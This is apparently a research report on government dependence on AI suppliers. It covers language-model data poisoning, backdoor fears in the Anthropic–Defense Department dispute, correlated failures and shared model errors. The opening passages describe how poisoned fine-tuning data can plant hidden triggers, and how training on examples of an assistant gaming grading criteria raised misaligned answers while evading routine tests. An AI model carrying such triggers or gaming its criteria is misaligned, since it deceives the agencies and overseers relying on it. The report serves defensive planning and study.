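Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers picked those constants for illustration, so the good fit is not a prediction. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

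The effect is not limited to German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its task when instructed that only the grade mattered. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning broadly at odds with what people would want from it, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a routine safety test would not have detected the problem.

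A benefits agency that checks a contractor's data separately could miss poisoned examples. Suppose the contractor supplies 5,000 example letters that all carry its own header, and a model trained on them alone looks harmless. The agency then adds 100,000 of its own letters in the same format but without the header. If the contractor's letters were poisoned, the header could become the trigger for harmful behavior in a model trained on both sets. The agency should therefore test the model it will deploy, trained on the full mixture, and include test letters with each source's distinctive marks.

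Removing those marks before training may also help. When Clarke and colleagues took the names out of every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions, but they have not tested this as a defence against a real attacker. Their language experiments cover only two small models and nearly all use a low-compute form of fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in large models. The effect also required clean data that resembled the poisoned data, and general-purpose examples did not produce it in the German experiment.

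### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The largest known withdrawal of a model from government began with a disagreement over contract terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

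On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

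Civilian agencies acted within days. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models immediately. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's AI. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That advice would have been more useful before the order. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to comply.

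Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's technical reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Whether Anthropic could interfere during an operation depends on how its model is hosted. The company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its role ended when it delivered a model to the department or a main contractor. After that, it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down the deployed model. To update the model, it had to supply a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving. This arrangement gives the developer little opportunity to change the model unnoticed or shut it down remotely, although the department still depends on its cloud providers.

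It does not rule out a backdoor that the developer built in before delivery. The government later relied on this possibility, and the poisoning experiments show why acceptance tests might miss such a backdoor. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A department that fears hidden backdoors has the same reason to fear them in models from Anthropic's competitors, so changing supplier does not solve the problem.

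The court doubted that the government feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close". The government also kept discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

Contractors could not tell how far the ban extended. Hegseth's post had prohibited "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers described a much narrower ban in court, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They said the designation then before the court did not stop contractors from using Claude on non-defence work. Under a general licence, contractors could also use it to write software for a national security system. One of Anthropic's partners had nonetheless switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

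The dispute went to two courts because the department had used two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) explained that one designation rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the other on section 4713 of title 41. The California court blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, together with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism. It added that the department could still choose a different supplier.

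Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that Claude therefore stayed off defence contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges ruled for the government on 25 September, holding that Hegseth had stayed within his powers. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

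The appeals ruling was 2–1, and Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to reconsider it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected a decision and thought the full court would probably take the case. For now, the appeals ruling supports Claude's exclusion from defence contracts, and the California ruling against the wider ban remains in force.

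The government cut its own civilian agencies off from Anthropic's models over another department's contract, and some lost access the same day. A civilian agency that had assessed Anthropic in January would probably have asked whether the company might fail, raise its prices or refuse to serve it, but Anthropic did none of these things to the civilian agencies. An agency should therefore plan for losing any single model, however reliable the supplier seems.

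### Foreign suppliers

A government has less power over a foreign supplier than over a domestic one. Hegseth could at least threaten to compel an American company to keep supplying its model. Lohn describes how the US Treasury forced GitHub, the American site that stores much of the world's open-source code, to restrict access in countries under US sanctions. China has since started building domestic alternatives, including a site called Gitee. Lohn takes this as a sign that rival governments understand the value of controlling distribution.

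He also saw a danger for everyone else, because attackers would gain another place to tamper with code and models if developers abroad began downloading them from the new sites. He therefore advised the US government to think about the long-term consequences before cutting rivals off. A domestic replacement protects a country if foreign suppliers withdraw, but its models and libraries can carry backdoors just as easily.

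American law has long treated foreign suppliers mainly as a source of tampering. In 2010 Congress passed what became section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry exposed defence systems to attack. The Defense Department's instructions two years later listed the threats as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the law to a company based in San Francisco.

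### Hosted models, open weights and building in house

A government can take over more of the supply chain, and each part it takes over brings its own work. In the table below, "open weights" means the developer publishes the numbers set during the model's training for anyone to download.

| Option | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | None | Developer, host, data, libraries | Checking for changes |
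| Developer's model on servers the government controls | Silent change and remote shutdown by the developer | Training data, new versions, licence | Testing each version before use |
| Open weights | Withdrawal or alteration of the copy already downloaded | Training data, libraries, new versions | Hosting, security, specialist staff |
| Building in house | The model developer | Libraries, hardware, outside data | Everything above, plus training |

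A hosted service needs the fewest staff, but it comes with rules its developer wrote for the general public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice or of dissatisfaction with Anthropic's fix. During an outbreak, though, waiting for a supplier to adjust its settings could lead to deaths.

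Freezing the version prevents unannounced changes, but an agency that stays on an approved version for two years also keeps that version's weaknesses. Newer models, for example, resist prompt injection much better than older ones. A sensible compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one on real cases for a few weeks, and switch once staff have reviewed the cases where the two disagree.

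With open weights, the agency can keep using its copy of the model for as long as it has computers to run it, without sending claimants' letters outside the agency. It can also test the model as much as it likes. But the weights do not reveal the training data. Lohn points out that a developer may release no data with a model, or may release a clean dataset after training on a malicious one. Attackers can download the same weights and practise their attacks on them. The agency also has to find its own engineers to secure the servers and replace the model when it becomes outdated.

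Building in house is realistic for small predictive models. A water company that wants to forecast pump failures already owns the sensor readings, and its engineers can train a model on a few ordinary computers, though the company still needs to check the software libraries it downloads. A language model is harder to build in house because it needs far more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion tokens of text. A government would have to collect most of that text from the same public web as everyone else, along with any documents an attacker had planted there.

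The choice should depend on which failure the function can least withstand. If benefits staff can read the letters themselves for a few days, a hosted model may be good enough, because losing it would only cause delays. An ambulance control room can wait only minutes, so any model it relies on should run on equipment it controls, in a version it has tested, and keep working when the internet connection fails.

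## What correlated failure is and how to calculate it

Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if each system failed independently. For example, an ambulance service that loses its dispatch model can ask a neighbouring service to take some of its calls, unless the neighbour uses the same model and has lost it too. A service can know exactly how reliable its own system is without knowing how many other services would fail at the same time.

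### How failures come to coincide

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail because of one shared fault or event. If 20 benefits offices use the same hosted language model and the host's data centre floods, all 20 lose access to it. If the developer releases a version that misreads dates, the offices stay open but all make the same mistake.

In a cascade, one system's failure causes the failure of others that depend on it. For example, a power cut can stop a telephone exchange, which keeps repair crews from coordinating and prolongs the power cut. This can happen even if the exchange and the power grid share no equipment. Economists studied cascades in banking long before AI. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how local bank failures in the 1930s set off others across the financial system.

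Market concentration describes who sells to whom. It is not itself a failure, but it matters because a fault at a dominant supplier can reach more customers. If 20 agencies bought from one developer but each ran a frozen version on its own servers, a bad update would not reach them all at once. Competing suppliers could also build their products on one model, even if there were 20 of them. That market would look healthy but still be a monoculture, in which many organisations use the same model or component for the same kind of decision.

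Independent systems can also fail together because they behave alike. Suppose several electricity companies build their own demand forecasts, but all use data from a decade of mild winters. In a severe freeze, every forecast is too low, so every company buys too little power in advance and they all compete for the same reserves. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this from the failure of one widely used model, and give the example of financial firms whose similar models lead them to trade the same way in a crisis.

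*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why training more models on the same data may not help. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type, and every company trains on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include no case of that type, and then every model may get such cases wrong, however many models are trained. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves that more data is generally the only remedy for errors of this kind. Other errors come from randomness in training, and retraining on the same data can then produce models that fail on different cases. Governments can only tell which kind of error is more common in the models they buy by measuring.

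### Three cases from ordinary software

The clearest examples come from ordinary software. No machine-learning model caused any of them.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to its software on Windows computers. The update made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the crashed computers could not reliably download a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. This was a common-cause failure, in which computers at unrelated organisations crashed on the same morning because they had all received the same file.

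The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 was also a cascade. Automated programs maintain the address record that other software uses to find DynamoDB, a database service, at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. One program fell behind and installed an old version of the record. A clean-up routine then deleted that version because it was out of date, which left the record blank. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but the service that starts new virtual servers depended on it and took about 11 hours longer to recover fully. Britain's tax authority and Lloyds Bank were among the organisations that had trouble that day. Customers could lose service without using the database themselves if something else they used depended on it.

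In October 2026 the common component was PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security*, 2026). Two flaws, more than ten years old, let outsiders run their own commands on a web server. Researchers had found the bugs in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team worked out how, with some help from AI. According to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), the flaws were in PHP itself, so sites built with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla could all be exposed. A government that had spread its websites across these rival products for safety would have gained no protection from the flaws.

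Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known attack attempt came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began soon after their release. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching around the world, and Whittaker judged that the operators had largely averted a wave of hacks. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument about shared components, since flaws in one component exposed most of the web and one set of patches could protect it.

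The closest case involving language models is the federal order against Anthropic in February 2026, when civilian agencies lost access to the same models within days, although the models still worked. Machine learning also makes shared failures that go undetected more likely. Staff notice at once when their computers crash, but if a shared model starts giving wrong answers, 20 agencies may keep using it for weeks, and comparing their results won't reveal the problem because they will all have the same errors.

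### The variance of the number of failures

Suppose N functions each fail in a given year with probability p. The correlation between two functions, written ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Assume that it is the same for every pair. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the yearly number spreads around that average, is:

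Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

When failures are independent, the variance is Np(1−p). Correlation adds ρp(1−p) for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of functions, and collecting the terms gives the expression in square brackets.

The bracket grows with N, so a correlation that hardly matters for two functions can matter a great deal for many. If ρ is 0.01, the variance rises by 1% for two functions but roughly triples for 200. A department checking one pair of systems at a time could reasonably conclude that the correlation was too small to matter.

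### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model attributes the correlation to shared causes of failure. Reliability engineers developed it for backup equipment in places such as nuclear power stations. It divides a component's failure probability p into two parts. A share β, equal to βp, comes from causes that stop every component at once, and the remaining (1−β)p comes from faults that affect one component alone.

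Suppose a power station has two backup pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time, and adding a third reduces the chance of losing them all to 0.0001%. Now suppose 10% of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables every pump (β = 10%). Two pumps then fail together about 0.11% of the time, and three about 0.10%, so the third pump adds almost no protection. A spare copy of a machine-learning model has a similar limitation. It helps if a server breaks, but an input that causes an error in the original will usually cause the same error in the copy, so β is close to 100% for that kind of failure.

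Engineers estimate β for machinery from failure records, and they often use values between about 1% and 10%. Machine learning in public functions has no comparable record yet, so any value is partly a guess. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause stops everything. The CrowdStrike update, for example, stopped systems only at organisations that used the product.

### Twenty functions

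If 20 public functions each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.004%, or about once in 26,000 years. This is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 5 to 20 failures.

Now let a tenth of the risk be a shared cause that stops all 20. That cause strikes with probability 0.2% a year, and each function also has a 1.8% chance of failing by itself. The chance of five or more failures is:

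0.002 + 0.998 × 0.000023 ≈ 0.2%

That is once in about 500 years, or some 50 times as often. The expected number of failures hardly moves, from 0.400 to 0.399. (The small drop arises because a function hit by both causes in one year counts only once.)

The last column of the table shows a different kind of correlation. One year in 20 is bad, perhaps because of extreme weather that was not in any model's training data, and each function has a 21% chance of failing that year. In other years the chance is 1%, so the average is still 2%.

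| 20 functions, each failing in 2% of years | Independent | Shared cause stops all 20 | One bad year in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between two functions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance of yearly failures | 0.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Chance of no failures | 67% | 69% | 78% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.004% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | Practically nil | 0.2% | Practically nil |
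| Average failures a year beyond the first four | 0.00004 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

The two correlated cases have almost the same correlation and variance, yet five or more failures are ten times as likely with bad years as with the shared cause. Losing all 20 is realistically possible only with the shared cause. A government can use the variance formula to see that it has a problem, but to plan for it, the government needs to know the cause and how many functions it would stop.

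Correlation also makes years without failures more common, which makes the risk harder to judge from experience. A government exposed to the shared cause has a 98% chance of going ten years without it occurring. Over that time, its record would probably look slightly better than that of a government whose functions fail independently.

Improving the reliability of individual functions barely changes the chance that many will fail in the same year. If engineers halve the 1.8% risk specific to each function, expected failures fall from 0.40 to 0.22 a year, but the chance of five or more stays at 0.2%. Reducing that chance requires addressing the shared cause, which often no single operator can do.

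### When losses grow faster than failures

If every failure cost the same, a government could ignore correlation when it worked out its average losses. Twenty failures in one year would cost as much as one failure a year for 20 years.

For critical functions that is rarely true, because the government can cope with only so many failures at once. Suppose it has four emergency teams, and each can keep one failed function going by hand. If all the failures in a year come at the same time, which is the worst case, up to four do little harm, and people suffer mainly from any beyond that. With independent failures, the average number of functions left without a team is 0.00004 a year. With the shared cause it is 0.032, nearly 800 times as many, although the total number of failures is the same.

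Losses may also rise more smoothly. If they grow with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures do 100 times the harm of one, the average loss is proportional to the variance in the number of failures plus the square of the expected number. That sum is 0.55 for the independent functions and 1.28 with the shared cause, so the expected harm more than doubles even though no function has become less reliable.

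### A shared system that is better defended

A shared system may be much more reliable than the separate ones it replaces. In a Belfer Center paper, Comiter compares industries where every company builds its own AI with industries where they all buy from a specialist. Companies that build their own cannot pool money or expertise for defence, but an attack on one may not work on the others. A specialist can invest more in protecting its system, but a successful attack would compromise every application that uses it. Comiter does not say which arrangement is better and expects different industries to adopt different ones.

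Whether a government should use one shared system depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. In the 20-function example, suppose a specialist offers one system for all 20 functions, with a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, compared with 2% for each of the present separate systems. Expected failures fall from 0.4 a year to 0.1, but the chance of losing five or more functions rises from 0.004% to 0.5%, about 130 times as high. If losses are proportional to failures, the government should accept the offer. If losses grow with the square of failures, the shared system does less harm than the separate ones only if its annual chance of failing is below 0.14%. It would have to be more than 14 times as reliable as each of them, which a supplier would find hard to prove.

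Attacks make the comparison worse for the shared system, because attackers choose when to strike. They also have more reason to spend months on a system that serves 20 functions than on one that serves a single office. Comiter saw the same danger in military datasets, which cost so much to prepare that the armed forces want to reuse them. An adversary who poisons one such dataset can affect every model later trained on it, and stealing the dataset is enough to let an adversary look for inputs that fool all of those models.

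He therefore wanted organisations to map in advance which datasets and models their systems share, so that when an attacker compromises a dataset, staff know at once which other systems are at risk. Operators lacked such maps when the PHP flaws emerged. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that they spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. A government would have at least as much trouble finding every contractor's product that calls a particular language model, since the model's name might not appear anywhere in the product.

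### Whether sharing a model does harm when nothing breaks

The usual argument against monoculture is that one shock can affect everyone at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) adds that sharing a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions even when the algorithm works normally.

In a small example based on their model, two hospitals each want to hire one nurse from the same three applicants, whose value to either hospital is 1, 0.5 and 0. Each hospital can rank the applicants with its own interview panel or with an algorithm that both can buy. Each panel ranks the best applicant first 51% of the time, and the algorithm does so 53% of the time. The two panels make their mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both hospitals the same list. The hospitals hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

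| Average value of hospital A's hire | B uses its own panel | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own panel | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| A uses the algorithm | 0.610 | 0.592 |

A and B each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then gets 0.592, slightly less than the 0.593 each would have had if neither had bought it.

The loss comes from the later hire. If both hospitals use the algorithm, the second hospital takes the next name on the same list, so one bad ranking can spoil both hires. A separate panel gives another opinion and may choose a good applicant whom the first hospital wrongly passed over. The algorithm raises the average value of the earlier hire from 0.663 to 0.683 but lowers that of the later one from 0.523 to 0.500.

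Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen however accurate the panels are. If the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the panels that both firms would sensibly adopt, even though their combined results would be worse. The loss is 0.3% in the hospital example and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. There is no loss under another standard model of ranking. When the algorithm is much better than the panels, everyone gains from sharing it.

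Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses its source of advice to suit itself, the firms together get at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources. The proof compares the firms' actual hires with the best possible arrangement. If rivals have already hired people worth at least half of that arrangement's value, the firms together have at least half of it. Otherwise, people worth more than half were still available, and firms could have hired them, or done as well, by changing their source of advice. Since no firm wants to change, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

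The limit on the loss depends on each source of advice being more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. This condition is reasonable in hiring but doubtful under attack, because an attacker who fools or poisons a shared algorithm can make the wrong order more likely. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if rankings can violate the condition without restriction, the loss has no limit.

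In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against the worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They reply that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however the firms rank them, so a shared algorithm changes only who those ten are. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the outcomes follow from one ranking.

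The reply works when the number of places is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan recognise. Benefits usually have no such limit, since anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to payment. Suppose housing, food and disability programmes each use a model that wrongly refuses 5% of families with irregular earnings. If the models err independently, about one such family in 8,000 loses all three payments. If the programmes share one model that makes the same errors in each, one in 20 loses all three. The total number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, but a family that loses one payment can often manage on the other two.

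Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture may stop learning. If every hospital follows the same model in choosing between two treatments, and the better treatment happens to do badly in its first few patients, the model may stop recommending it and nobody will discover the mistake. Separate groups of hospitals are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. In simulations with two options and 1,000 choices, the combined results were more likely to identify the better option when the decision-makers were divided into more independent groups. Hedden and Raghavan note that a little deliberate experimentation, or a few people who ignore the advice, can solve the problem. Hospitals could experiment through clinical trials.

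Their main remedy is an ensemble, which combines many models into one. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose value the firms could estimate only roughly. The candidates hired were worst on average when firms shared one ordinary algorithm, better when each firm used its own, and best when all firms shared an ensemble that averaged the separate algorithms' estimates. They are unsure whether anyone could build such an ensemble in practice, because somebody would still have to pay for all the separate models.

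For critical functions, an ensemble solves only part of the problem. Hedden and Raghavan study the quality of decisions in settings like hiring, leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, and mention computer security only in a footnote. An average of 20 models may well be more accurate than any one of them, but if all 20 functions get that average from one hosted service, they all lose it when the service goes down.

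## Whether using different models prevents shared failures

To reduce the risk of shared failures, a government can buy models from several suppliers. A benefits agency might use one company's model to read claimants' letters and another's to check the first model's decisions, or keep the second model ready in case the first goes down. Both plans assume that when one model fails, the other usually won't.

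Suppose two models each get 50 of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and staff review every case on which the models disagree. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on only two or three cases, so staff find nearly all the mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on about 17 cases, which staff never see. Staff review 67 cases and find the other 33 of the first model's 50 mistakes. The second model is still useful, but staff miss nearly seven times as many errors as the agency would expect if the models' errors were independent.

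### Separately written programs

Engineers once had the same hope for ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the programs, and the system uses the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more.

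Six of the programs made no errors, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities often failed on the same tests. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than suggested by calculations that assume programs fail independently, but not that it is useless.

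In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. When two programs from different agent systems both made errors, they failed on exactly the same tests more than half the time. To find the smallest circle around three points, many programs wrongly used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

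Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio that decided by majority. But hardly any actual trio fits that average. The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail the same 419 tests. In that pattern, a trio with two or three of those programs fails all 419 tests, and any other trio outvotes the mistake. About 31% of possible trios would fail this way. A buyer who picked three programs by brand could not have known which kind of trio it had.

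Both experiments used the same small specification, so the exact figures may not apply to other software. But they show that separate development, by people or by models, is not enough to make failures independent.

### How to measure shared errors

The simplest measure of shared failure is how often two models are both right or both wrong on a question, but it is misleading when both models are accurate. Suppose each model gets 95% of 1,000 questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on an average of 2.5 questions, and their results match on 90.5% of questions, mostly because both are right. If both are wrong on 30 questions instead, their results match on 96%. The measure rises by only 5.5 percentage points, although there are 12 times as many joint failures.

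Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, this is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 0 means independence and 1 means the models always succeed and fail together. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

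Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a measure that is easier to interpret. Among the questions that both models get wrong, they count how often the wrong answers are the same. An agency that relies on disagreement as a warning would miss these matching errors, whereas two different wrong answers would at least alert someone. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong, so a buyer needs that figure too.

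### Mistakes that language models share

Kim and colleagues compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected at random.

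Pairs of models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but only by about seven percentage points on the first leaderboard and two on the second. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even across companies. Brand can be a poor guide to shared errors. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

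Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were, even after adjusting for accuracy. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If an agency uses one model to approve another's work, the checker may therefore be most likely to approve errors it would have made itself.

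Both studies rely on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old. The studies may also overstate the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. And if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Joint failures can become less common even as the correlation between two models' errors rises. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong in 8.8% of cases. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in only 2.6%. The agency is safer with the newer pair, although the second model is right in a slightly smaller share of the cases the first gets wrong.

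Accuracy can matter more than diversity when an agency chooses a model to check another model's output. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept a false claim, using 15 open models from five families. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

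The chance that both models are wrong depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, as well as on the correlation ρ:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose the benefits agency's main model is wrong 5% of the time. A checker from another model family is also wrong 5% of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the main model's, so both are wrong in about 1.5% of cases. A checker from the same family is wrong 2% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, so both are wrong in about 1.2% of cases. The more accurate checker is the better choice here, even though its errors are more strongly correlated.

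Adding more models does not reliably prevent shared failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly disadvantages voting, because weaker models had equal votes and the researchers used the correct answers to identify the best model. An agency could still identify its best model the same way, using a few hundred of its own past cases.

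### Weaker evidence from markets and forecasts

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven models how they would trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The more capable two models were, the more strongly the remaining parts of their decisions were correlated. Whether the models had the same supplier made no significant difference.

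That last result is too weak to support the boldest conclusion drawn from it, that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. The seven models formed only 21 pairs, of which at most four can have shared a supplier, and a sample that small could easily miss the modest effect that Kim and colleagues found in hundreds of models. The experiment does support the narrower claim that a different supplier does not guarantee different behaviour, since averaging the models' decisions could remove only about half of the unexplained variation, however many models were used.

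*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that the models behave like one forecaster with some noise.

The calculation exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which alone produces a correlation. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. The true dependence between the three models may be substantial, but 0.77 is not a usable estimate of it.

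### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious cause of shared failures. Developers gather much of their text from the same public web, so their datasets share misconceptions and gaps. Spiro found that the models overestimated some topics more than others, in a pattern similar to that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. The evidence is weak because it covers only five topics, but it gives a reason to doubt that a human reviewer will always notice what a model missed.

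Developers also use similar methods. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, models with the same basic architecture agreed on errors about eight percentage points more often than models with different ones. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that switching to a different kind of architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

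Another cause is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. A government could buy from two companies whose models were both trained on a third model's answers. It could not learn this from the companies' names, and might not learn it from the contracts.

Rising capability may also make models' errors more similar. As models improve, they stop making the easy mistakes that used to distinguish them, and the remaining errors may come from questions that are hard for all models. This is plausible but incomplete, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Most of these studies observe existing models, so the causes are hard to separate. Distillation is easier to study because researchers can carry it out themselves and compare the models before and after.

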